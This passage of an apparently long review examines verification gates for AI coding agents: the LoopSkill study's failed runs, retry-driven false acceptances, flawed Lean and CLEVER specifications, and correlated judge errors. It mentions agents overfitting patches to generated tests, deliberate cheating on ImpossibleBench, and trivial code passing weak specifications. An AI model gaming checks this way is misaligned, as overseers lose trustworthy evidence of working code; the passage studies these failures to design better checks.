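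Comparing results task by task is fairer than comparing these totals, since some tasks are harder than others. Zhao and colleagues had valid scores for both LoopSkill and the reviewed agent on 18 tasks. The two had the same result on 14, and only the reviewed agent solved the other four. Its success rate was therefore 22 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 6 to 44.

The interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Zhao and colleagues calculated it by repeatedly drawing 18 tasks at random from their 18, with repeats allowed, and recomputing the difference. LoopSkill never won a task, so no draw could favour it. An exact test gives a better idea of the uncertainty. If each condition were equally likely to win a task on which they differed, all four such tasks would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so the result isn't strong evidence of a difference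 between the conditions.

LoopSkill lost six tasks to the ordinary agent, won none and tied 13. The same calculation gives 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. This is stronger evidence, although Zhao and colleagues had planned the comparison only as a secondary one.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the study while it was running. They had planned 140 runs, with LoopSkill and the reviewed agent on 60 tasks and the ordinary agent on 20 of those. After seeing interim results, they cut the study to the 20 shared tasks, partly for lack of time and resources. They had picked those 20 earlier without looking at any outcomes, so they couldn't have chosen tasks to suit a particular result. But they decided to stop after seeing results, and stopping when a difference looks large can exaggerate it. They therefore call the study exploratory.

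In the 14 completed runs outside the reduced study, LoopSkill solved 3 of 8 and the reviewed agent solved 2 of 6, which is little evidence of a difference. These runs are too few to overturn the main result, but they show that it is unsettled.

The reviewed agent also solved fewer tasks than the ordinary one, whereas review raised success rates in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of 17 designs. With so few tasks, chance could explain this. So could the 30-minute limit, because it included the reviewer's time.

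### Where the strict runs stopped

Zhao and colleagues judge a workflow on four measures and report each one separately:

| Measure | Question | Result for LoopSkill |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Does it refuse steps that the evidence doesn't support? | It rejected many requests, but the study has no false acceptance rate |
| Liveness | Can legitimate work reach the end of the procedure? | 0 of 19 runs did |
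| Efficacy | Does the patch pass the hidden tests? | 7 of 19 did |
| Cost | How much time and money does the control use? | All its steps counted towards the 30 minutes, with no full count of tokens or money |

The liveness result is much firmer than the comparison of solved tasks. LoopSkill finished none of its 19 runs, which would happen only about 5% of the time if its true completion rate under these conditions were one in seven.

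The hidden tests found correct patches for seven tasks among the frozen files, but LoopSkill had accepted none of them. A company that used only formally completed work would have received nothing from these 19 runs. Like a gate that rejects everything, LoopSkill made no false acceptances because it accepted no work as finished.

The team sorted the 19 failures by the reason LoopSkill recorded when each run stopped:

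| Stage | Runs | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up and identifying the task | 6 | The Gateway rejected the opening request, or a task's identifier didn't arrive in time |
| Linking the report to the patch | 8 | The report's reference to the patch didn't match the one the Gateway expected |
| Sending messages and recovering lost ones | 3 | LoopSkill had sent a message but couldn't confirm its result before time ran out |
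| Setup and policy | 2 | One agent broke the start-up procedure, and another tried to open a forbidden private file |

At least one of these stops was clearly right, because an agent should not open the private file. The three lost messages are harder to judge. If LoopSkill had resent a message without knowing what had happened to the original, two agents might have started the same job. LoopSkill prevented that by refusing to resend, but this left the run with nothing to do.

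Most of the other failures had little to do with code quality. The agents had to copy long identifiers between systems, choose the right hash from several, and fill in requests with exact field names. Two of the eight reporting failures were recorded as caused by a patch reference that used the wrong algorithm. Two of the start-up failures were timeouts before the coordinator had dispatched the task, so the editing agent never got to attempt it.

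Zhao and colleagues devised these categories after seeing the failures, and the recorded reason for a failure may not be its underlying cause. But the pattern fits a simple calculation. A successful run needed at least ten operations after start-up: four to assign the work and accept the result, four to do the same for the review, and two to close the run. If each operation works 90% of the time and failures are independent, 35% of runs finish (0.9¹⁰). If each works 80% of the time, 11% finish. Agents can retry a failed operation, but retries take time.

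Zhao and colleagues propose keeping the checks but having ordinary code fill in the forms instead of the model. Code can compute a hash, look up the current version number and enter the sender's identity without error. The agent would then decide how to fix the bug and how to respond to the reviewer. Nidus already does something similar with its single command for submitting test evidence. Zhao and colleagues haven't yet tested a revised LoopSkill, so they don't know how many of the 19 runs it would have saved.

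### What each extra step costs

Even a procedure that never fails takes time away from the task. Suppose an agent needs five minutes for each attempt to fix a bug, and each attempt has a 20% chance of success. In 30 minutes it can make six attempts, with a 74% chance (1 − 0.8⁶) that at least one works. If the procedure takes 12 of those minutes, the agent has time for only three full attempts, and the chance falls to 49%.

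Nobody knows how much of LoopSkill's deficit comes from lost time. Zhao and colleagues recommend that future studies record coding time and procedure time separately. A longer time limit would make a fixed start-up time matter less, but they caution that longer tasks may also give the procedure more opportunities to fail.

An unnecessary rejection can also damage correct work. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) had agents repair 30 short Python programs and forced them to keep revising their answers. After one revision, 82.0% of the programs were correct. After two, only 67.3% were, even though 84.7% had been correct at some point. A gate that rejects correct code because a form was filled in badly risks the same outcome.

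The same study contains a good argument for strict gates. One program was supposed to shift each letter of a message four places along the alphabet, but the faulty version shifted it twelve. The agent corrected the error, but on the next revision it received an old test trace from the faulty version and changed the four back to twelve. A rule that evidence must match the current files would have withheld that trace. Gao and colleagues therefore separate finding a correct patch from keeping, verifying and submitting it. A gate with checkpoints helps mainly with keeping it. If the gate had recognized and saved each correct program, the final rate could have been close to 84.7%.

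### Strict workflows that finish

LoopSkill's failure to finish isn't typical of strict gates. Aria's gate, the Coq kernel, is about as strict as a check can be, yet Aria completed every proof in its main test. Its agent had to pass a check of the proof itself but had no identifiers to copy. Aria also allowed many retries for each lemma, whereas LoopSkill had 30 minutes in total.

There is also some evidence from commercial software. MewDesign's workflow, like LoopSkill, ties every approval to an exact version. In the period Pang and colleagues examined, five pull requests reached the point where their version was locked for testing. Three went on to a test release and two stopped before anyone merged them, so the workflow could both complete a release and stop a change. However, people approved the important steps, and some rules depended on agents following written procedures. With only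 five pull requests and no comparison group, the study can't show whether the workflow produced better software than a simpler one.

A gate can also work as designed without improving the software. *Admitted Is Not Effective* (2026) describes a system that reviews its own work and writes rules for later runs. Gates check each rule's origin and supporting evidence, and they worked as designed throughout the study. By the tenth version, the system had added 48 rules, including 31 that required agents to verify something. But agents with these rules solved 56 of 240 tasks, compared with 62 before the rules were added. They solved 5 tasks that had previously failed and failed 11 that had previously been solved, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.21).

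These gates established that a rule had proper support, but not that it would help anyone fix a bug. The system's reviewer commented on only 42% of the 681 pull requests that went on to fail hidden tests, so enforcing its verdicts would not have caught the faults it never mentioned.

### What a fair comparison would need

Both teams tested systems that they had built themselves. Huang and colleagues registered their main comparison beforehand, which left less room for choices that favoured their system, but in August 2026 their project page still listed the code and experiment data as awaiting release. Much of their other evidence comes from using the system to develop itself, where reviewers raised 1,007 findings across 565 pieces of work. Those counts don't show what would have happened without the gate. Zhao and colleagues reported a result that counts against their own system, so bias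 in its favour is less of a concern. The more likely problem is a flaw in their implementation, and the result may not apply to a better-built workflow with the same rules.

A fairer experiment would keep the model, tasks, instructions, visible tests and budget the same and change only the gate. *Vibe Building* (2026) does this for agents that design physical structures. It compares gates within the same loop, on the same 60 problems, with three runs of each. A deterministic physics check examines every submitted design, whatever the gate decided. The results include successes, false passes, wasted computation and time.

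The same work shows why one score isn't enough. When its designers added a gate that checked whether a structure could be built, the share of designs that passed the basic check fell by 29.7 percentage points, but the rate of certified success rose by 9.7 points. The basic pass rate alone would have made the stricter gate look like a mistake.

For software, the natural conditions to compare are no gate, a reviewer whose findings are only advisory, and the same reviewer with an enforced verdict. Hidden tests should score the final files from every run, including the rejected ones. This gives four counts: correct work accepted, correct work rejected, faulty work accepted and faulty work rejected. Huang and colleagues' main figures cover only faulty work accepted. In LoopSkill's 19 runs, every correct patch was rejected, but the study didn't measure how the Gateway would treat deliberately planted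 invalid evidence.

If an experiment uses only one time limit, that choice can decide the result. At 30 minutes, a long start-up procedure is a serious disadvantage. Over several hours it might hardly matter, and the ability to recover from an interruption might start to help. An experimenter could run every condition at both lengths, and give the plain agent any tokens that the reviewer would have used.

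The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. In *Admitted Is Not Effective*, 103 of 120 issues had the same result in all four runs, so only the other 17 could reveal a difference between conditions. LoopSkill and the reviewed agent differed on 4 of 18 tasks. At that rate, an experiment needs about 27 tasks to produce six disagreements. With fewer than six, the exact test can't give a p-value below the usual 5% threshold, and with six it does so only if they all favor the same system. The original 60 tasks would have produced about 13 disagreements.

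## What can a passing check fail to show?

The hidden tests used to compare gates can also be wrong. Like any deterministic check, they give repeatable results but cover only what someone thought to test.

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, found an example in their own benchmark. One task asked for a program that simulates fluid flow, which normally means dividing space into a grid and calculating the flow from cell to cell. A 134-line program with no grid could get full marks, as long as one field of its output had the right name. The program evaluated formulas printed in the task description and always reported zero for the required measure of numerical error. The checker graded that reported number instead of calculating the error from the flow.

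The same thing can happen in Lean. Here is an invented example:

```
def isEven (n : Nat) : Bool := true

theorem isEven_correct (n : Nat) (h : n % 2 = 0) :
    isEven n = true := rfl
```

A function meant to tell even numbers from odd ones returns "true" for every number. The theorem requires only that the function return "true" for every even number, which it does, so Lean accepts the proof. The author forgot to require "false" for odd numbers. The file contains no `sorry` and no added axiom, so a build check and an axiom check would both pass.

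### Retrying until something passes

Retries give a faulty patch more chances to get through. How much of the accepted work is wrong depends also on how often the agent is right. Suppose that each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The check accepts all right work, and it accepts wrong work with probability *f*. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

```
right and accepted:   p
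wrong and accepted:   (1 − p) f
wrong and rejected:   (1 − p)(1 − f)
```

After a rejection, the agent tries again with the same odds, so rejections only delay the result. The share of accepted work that is wrong is therefore

```
share wrong = (1 − p) f / (p + (1 − p) f)
```

With *f* = 0.05, the results are:

| Chance that an attempt is right | Average attempts until one passes | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
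|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 49% |
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 83% |

The check is equally accurate in every row. In the last row, the agent produces so little correct work that most of what passes is incorrect work that the check missed.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, pointed out that extra attempts cannot raise accuracy above this limit, even if computation is free. When they counted each false acceptance as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten, under the same assumption. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a more general formula that allows for checks that reject some right work, which further raises the share of accepted work that is wrong.

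In the formula, the share of accepted work that is wrong doesn't depend on how many attempts the supervisor allows. In practice, a limit matters because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose *p* is 0.5 for half the tasks and 0.01 for the other half, and *f* is still 0.05. Then 13% of the accepted work is wrong with one attempt per task, 21% with up to five attempts, and 44% with no limit. By the sixth attempt the agent has finished nearly all the easy tasks, so about 81% of the passes from then on are wrong. A supervisor could accept early passes automatically and send late ones to a person.

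### When attempts are not independent

Real attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In Iyengar's data, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them. The figure calculated from the model's measured success rate on each problem is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

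Mistakes also recur across LLM-generated programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined about 650 partly correct programs and found that many shared the same underlying fault, even when they failed different tests. A deterministic check will keep catching a fault it has caught once, but a program with a fault the check misses will pass the first time that fault appears.

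This can make the formula far too pessimistic. Suppose the tests for 5% of tasks accept anything, while the tests for the other 95% catch every mistake. The average *f* is still 0.05. With *p* = 0.01, about 5% of the accepted work is wrong if attempts are unlimited, instead of the 83% the formula gives, and 35% is wrong if the limit is ten attempts. A supervisor's designer therefore needs to know whether a check's errors are spread over many tasks or concentrated in a few.

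The error rate also depends on which model does the work. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Iyengar found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes seem harder to catch, but its accepted work can still be better because it makes fewer of them. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, the formula would put the share of accepted programs that are wrong at 12% for the weak model and 3% for the strong one. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. But a team that switches models can't assume the old value of *f* still holds.

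Error feedback also changes the odds that a passing result is wrong, because it steers the agent towards whatever the check accepts. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 449 real bug reports, using tests that a model had written from each report. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 first patches that passed the generated tests (21.8%) failed the hidden official ones. The other 220 patches went through up to 15 rounds of repair with feedback. Of the 22 that then passed the generated tests, 14 (63.6%) failed the hidden ones.

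Part of that difference must come from the tasks, since the repaired patches were for bugs the model had already failed to fix. Showing the model only "pass" or "fail" helped little, as 8 of the 14 patches that passed with only that feedback were still wrong. Hiding tests nearly eliminated the deliberate cheating in ImpossibleBench, but it can't correct a test that is based on a misunderstanding. Both models in the study are now old, so current agents may have quite different rates.

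### An audit of proofs that Lean had accepted

A proof checker without bugs accepts only correct proofs, but the theorem proved may not be the one somebody wanted. Stroebl and colleagues treat a proof checker as never accepting wrong work, which is true only of the proof. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how often the theorem was not the intended one in their own project. They had agents formalize a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject that Mathlib hardly covers.

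An ordinary Python program ran the project in cycles. In each cycle, a Planner chose a target, a Worker wrote the Lean code, and an Evaluator scored the progress from −2 to 2. After four or more consecutive scores of zero or below, the program called in a Consultant. The agents remembered nothing between cycles and communicated through files in the repository.

The program also enforced three gates, regardless of the Evaluator's verdict. Changed files had to compile before the Worker could commit them. The total number of `sorry` placeholders could not rise, except for occasional increases with a stated reason. The Worker's commits had to stay within the scope the Planner had declared.

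After 388 cycles, the project had 59,340 lines of Lean and complete proofs for 84 of the book's 175 statements. The paper lists another 12 statements as unfinished, although its search of the files found no `sorry` and no added axioms.

Meek and colleagues then had a judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compare 95 Lean statements with the book's. The judge checked whether each statement in a pair implied the other. It marked a translation as faithful if both implications held, and as stronger, which is acceptable, if only the Lean statement implied the book's. If the Lean statement did not imply the book's, the judge normally marked the translation as different. It marked 51 as faithful, 4 as stronger and 40 as different, so 42% of the statements did not establish what the book claims.

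The differences followed a few patterns:

- *Missing parts.* One definition in the book introduces three related quantities, but the Lean version defines only one of them.
- *Extra assumptions.* One theorem in Lean requires a bound on the size of a matrix that the book does not require.
- *Special cases.* Theorem 550A concerns a type of matrix of any size *n*. The project has seven separate theorems, for *n* = 1 to 7, and no theorem for larger matrices.

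None of the three gates compares a Lean statement with the book. The limit on `sorry` placeholders doesn't discourage weaker statements either, because they are easier to prove.

The 42% is probably somewhat too high. Two of the researchers regraded 20 verdicts and agreed with 18. In the other two, the judge had rejected a translation that they considered faithful. If it made this mistake at the same rate throughout, about a third of the statements were really different. In a second audit, one model translated the Lean back into English without seeing the book, and another compared the result with the original. This audit found that 40% were different, but the two audits agreed on only 72.6% of individual statements, so the totals are more trustworthy than any single verdict.

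The first method also found differences in 18% of the statements in RepoProver, a large project on algebraic combinatorics. Meek and colleagues suggest that Mathlib's better coverage of that subject explains the lower figure.

### Specifications that people got wrong

In that project, agents wrote the theorem statements. People wrote the reference specifications in CLEVER, the set of 161 Lean programming tasks, yet Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of them. They sent every finding to CLEVER's authors, who accepted them all. Some of the errors are easy to describe:

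| Task | Error in the specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Its conditions hold automatically if the output is empty | A function that returns nothing useful passes |
| 89 | It shifts letters in the wrong direction | It requires decryption instead of encryption |
| 94 | It has an inequality the wrong way round | It asks for the smallest prime instead of the largest |
| 110 | It works in one direction only, like the `isEven` theorem | A function that always answers "YES" passes |

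Mistakes in writing Lean affected 48 of the 80 specifications. The most common, in 15 tasks, was confusing "P and Q" with "if P then Q". For example, a specification for division might say "the divisor is not zero, and the answer is correct", which no program can satisfy when the divisor is zero. It should say "if the divisor is not zero, the answer is correct". Missing brackets caused another 12 errors, and 21 specifications were based on a misinterpretation of the task.

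Sosso and colleagues ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. For the 81 tasks with flawed reference specifications, the agents still produced code with a valid proof of correctness in 34, 33 and 24 cases respectively. Specifications that omitted a requirement were especially easy to satisfy. Claude's agent succeeded on 13 of these 17, but on only 21 of the other 64. Trying to prove the code correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications.

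Comparing two specifications worked much better. The agent wrote its own specification from the English description, without seeing the reference, and then tried to prove the two equivalent. When it couldn't, it had to explain why, and many of the explanations identified an error in the reference.

Equivalence to a reference specification is a poor acceptance test. Claude's agent wrote a defensible specification for 159 of the 161 tasks but could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference. Most of the others failed because the reference was wrong, and 13 tasks had two reasonable readings. A proof of equivalence can also be empty, because CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either.

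### Checks that limit the work from opposite sides

One remedy is to pair checks so that the easy way to pass one fails the other. For `isEven`, a second theorem could require "false" for every odd number. A function that always returns "true" would then fail the second theorem, and one that always returns "false" would fail the first.

In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) applied this idea to part of a compiler, the software that turns source code into a program a computer can run. Compilers try to work out some bits of a result in advance. If the last bits of two whole numbers are both 1, for example, the last bit of their sum must be 0. Regehr asked Codex to write functions that make such deductions.

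A function of this kind is *sound* if it never claims to know a bit that could turn out differently, so one that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A function is *precise* if it finds as many of the knowable bits as possible, though one that guesses every bit also looks precise and is often wrong. Regehr gave Codex one tool that verified soundness and another that measured precision. The results were better than any Regehr had seen in a real compiler or in the group's earlier research.

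The two tools didn't limit the size of the code, and Codex wrote some rather large functions. Regehr notes that a size limit would be easy to add. This is one expert's account of one kind of task. A program can measure both properties in this task, but many requirements can't be measured that way.

### Property tests and differential tests

An ordinary test covers one example. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends *property tests*, in which a person states a rule that must always hold and a program generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. The rule might be that decoding an encoded message returns the original, that an account balance never goes below zero, or that running a clean-up twice has the same effect as running it once.

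Osmani also recommends *differential tests*, which run the old and new versions of a system on the same inputs and report any differences. They suit a rewrite, where the old system shows what the new one should do. The tester has to ignore harmless differences, such as spacing, and keep a list of intended changes.

Random inputs can reveal many bugs that a fixed test suite misses. A C compiler written by Claude passed a demanding standard test suite and other checks, but Regehr reports that it still had 34 bugs that made it produce wrong programs. In an earlier post, Regehr (2026) cites results from two tools that generate random C programs: the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen.

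Random tests catch a bug only if they generate an input that triggers it. In the date example, the agent's first attempt failed only on 29 February in years divisible by 400, a date that occurs once every 146,097 days. A test that drew 1,000 dates at random would have a 0.7% chance of including one. A test that tried the last days of February in every year from 1 to 4000 would find the bug, but its author would first have to suspect leap years.

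A test generator can also stop finding bugs while many remain. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) report that Csmith seemed to have reached this point with two major compilers, but other methods then found many more bugs in them. An earlier study that ran property tests on CLEVER's specifications flagged 18 tasks, while Sosso and colleagues found 80 flawed references.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) mentions another limit of differential tests. Two programs that agree may share a bug, and if they disagree, at least one is wrong but the test doesn't show which.

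### Tests and judges that share the agent's mistake

Tests that an agent writes may contain the same misunderstanding as its code, as in the regex-log task. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests a model wrote after seeing faulty code caught significantly fewer faults than tests written independently. Adding more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this. In *Verification Trap* (2026), the tests came from a false premise about the task. Increasing their number from 5 to 30 helped modestly on one benchmark, but on another it hardly changed how often they led to the wrong program.

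A second agent can write the tests instead of the one that wrote the code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that this helps only if the second agent doesn't pick up the first one's interpretation of the task, for example by reading its code or explanation. A supervisor can keep the two separate by giving the test writer only the task description, but two copies of the same model may still share blind spots.

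Meek and colleagues' two questions are a good template for a judge that compares Lean theorems with a textbook, because a person can check each answer separately. In their second audit, the team also used a different model family for the final comparison to reduce shared blind spots.

Adding more judges doesn't always catch more errors. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them each passed at least six of eight model judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of hard science questions, the same change cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. A majority vote reinforces the verdict most judges already give, so it helps when most of them can detect the mistake.

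A better judge may still make the same errors as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer.

### What a person can approve

Trellis keeps the part that a person must approve short, but a short specification can still be wrong. The specifications in CLEVER each describe a single function, and people got half of them wrong. As with other checks, it is safer to test a specification first, with a correct program it should accept and several bad ones it should reject. A function that always returns "true" would have exposed the gap in the `isEven` theorem. Sosso and colleagues similarly recommend running property tests and a judge on specifications while people are writing them.

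Some requirements are hard to specify. Regehr knows of no good automatic check for software architecture or unnecessary complexity, and warns that random testing can miss security flaws such as misuse of a cryptographic library. The coding agent that wrote JustHTML, a program for reading web pages, had a large test suite but still produced a poor architecture. The developer had to guide it through reorganizing the code.

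### When the goal is still unclear

All these remedies depend on somebody knowing what the finished work should do. Kenny (2026), in *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver*, argues that running an agent until fixed tests pass works badly for a product feature that its developers don't yet understand. The tests cover what the team already knows but miss the important failures. For example, a screen can look finished but save nothing, or a score can reward something no user wants.

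Suppose a team wants `parse_date` to understand dates as people type them, and writes 40 examples. If most users write "29/2/24" but the examples contain only full month names, the agent can keep raising its score without helping those users. Strict enforcement would make this worse, because the supervisor would reject a useful change that broke one of the less important examples.

Kenny addresses this by separating a *floor* from a *direction*. The floor consists of deterministic tests for behaviour that already works, and any failure becomes the next job. To find a direction, the loop sends a real request through the product as a user would and looks for the largest shortfall. Finding it may require a screenshot, repeated trials or a person's opinion. Once the agent has fixed the shortfall, it adds a test to the floor.

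Between rounds, people can change what the loop measures. Kenny controls these changes by sorting files into three groups. The agent may edit *free* files. It may suggest changes to *propose* files and present evidence for them, but a person decides whether to make them. It may not edit *frozen* files, which include the approved requests and the scoring rules. The agent may add a new check but may not weaken an old one, and it may not change a part of the product and the measure of that part in the same round.

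Kenny describes one team's practice and gives no figures, so it isn't clear how much the method improves the product. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence that checks need revision. They found 28 defects in their own checkers, 24 of which caused the checkers to reject correct work. They had at first blamed the model for 27 of the 28.

They now look for two warning signs. One is a required score that even the method the task prescribes can't reach. The other is several independently written programs that agree with each other but disagree with the checker. Since models share mistakes, such agreement is only a reason to inspect the checker.

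After Liu and colleagues repair a checker, they rescore the old submissions if the task description is unchanged. If the repair adds information to the description, they rerun the agents, because the earlier runs lacked that information. A supervisor can likewise run a revised check on its last checkpoint before the agent continues.
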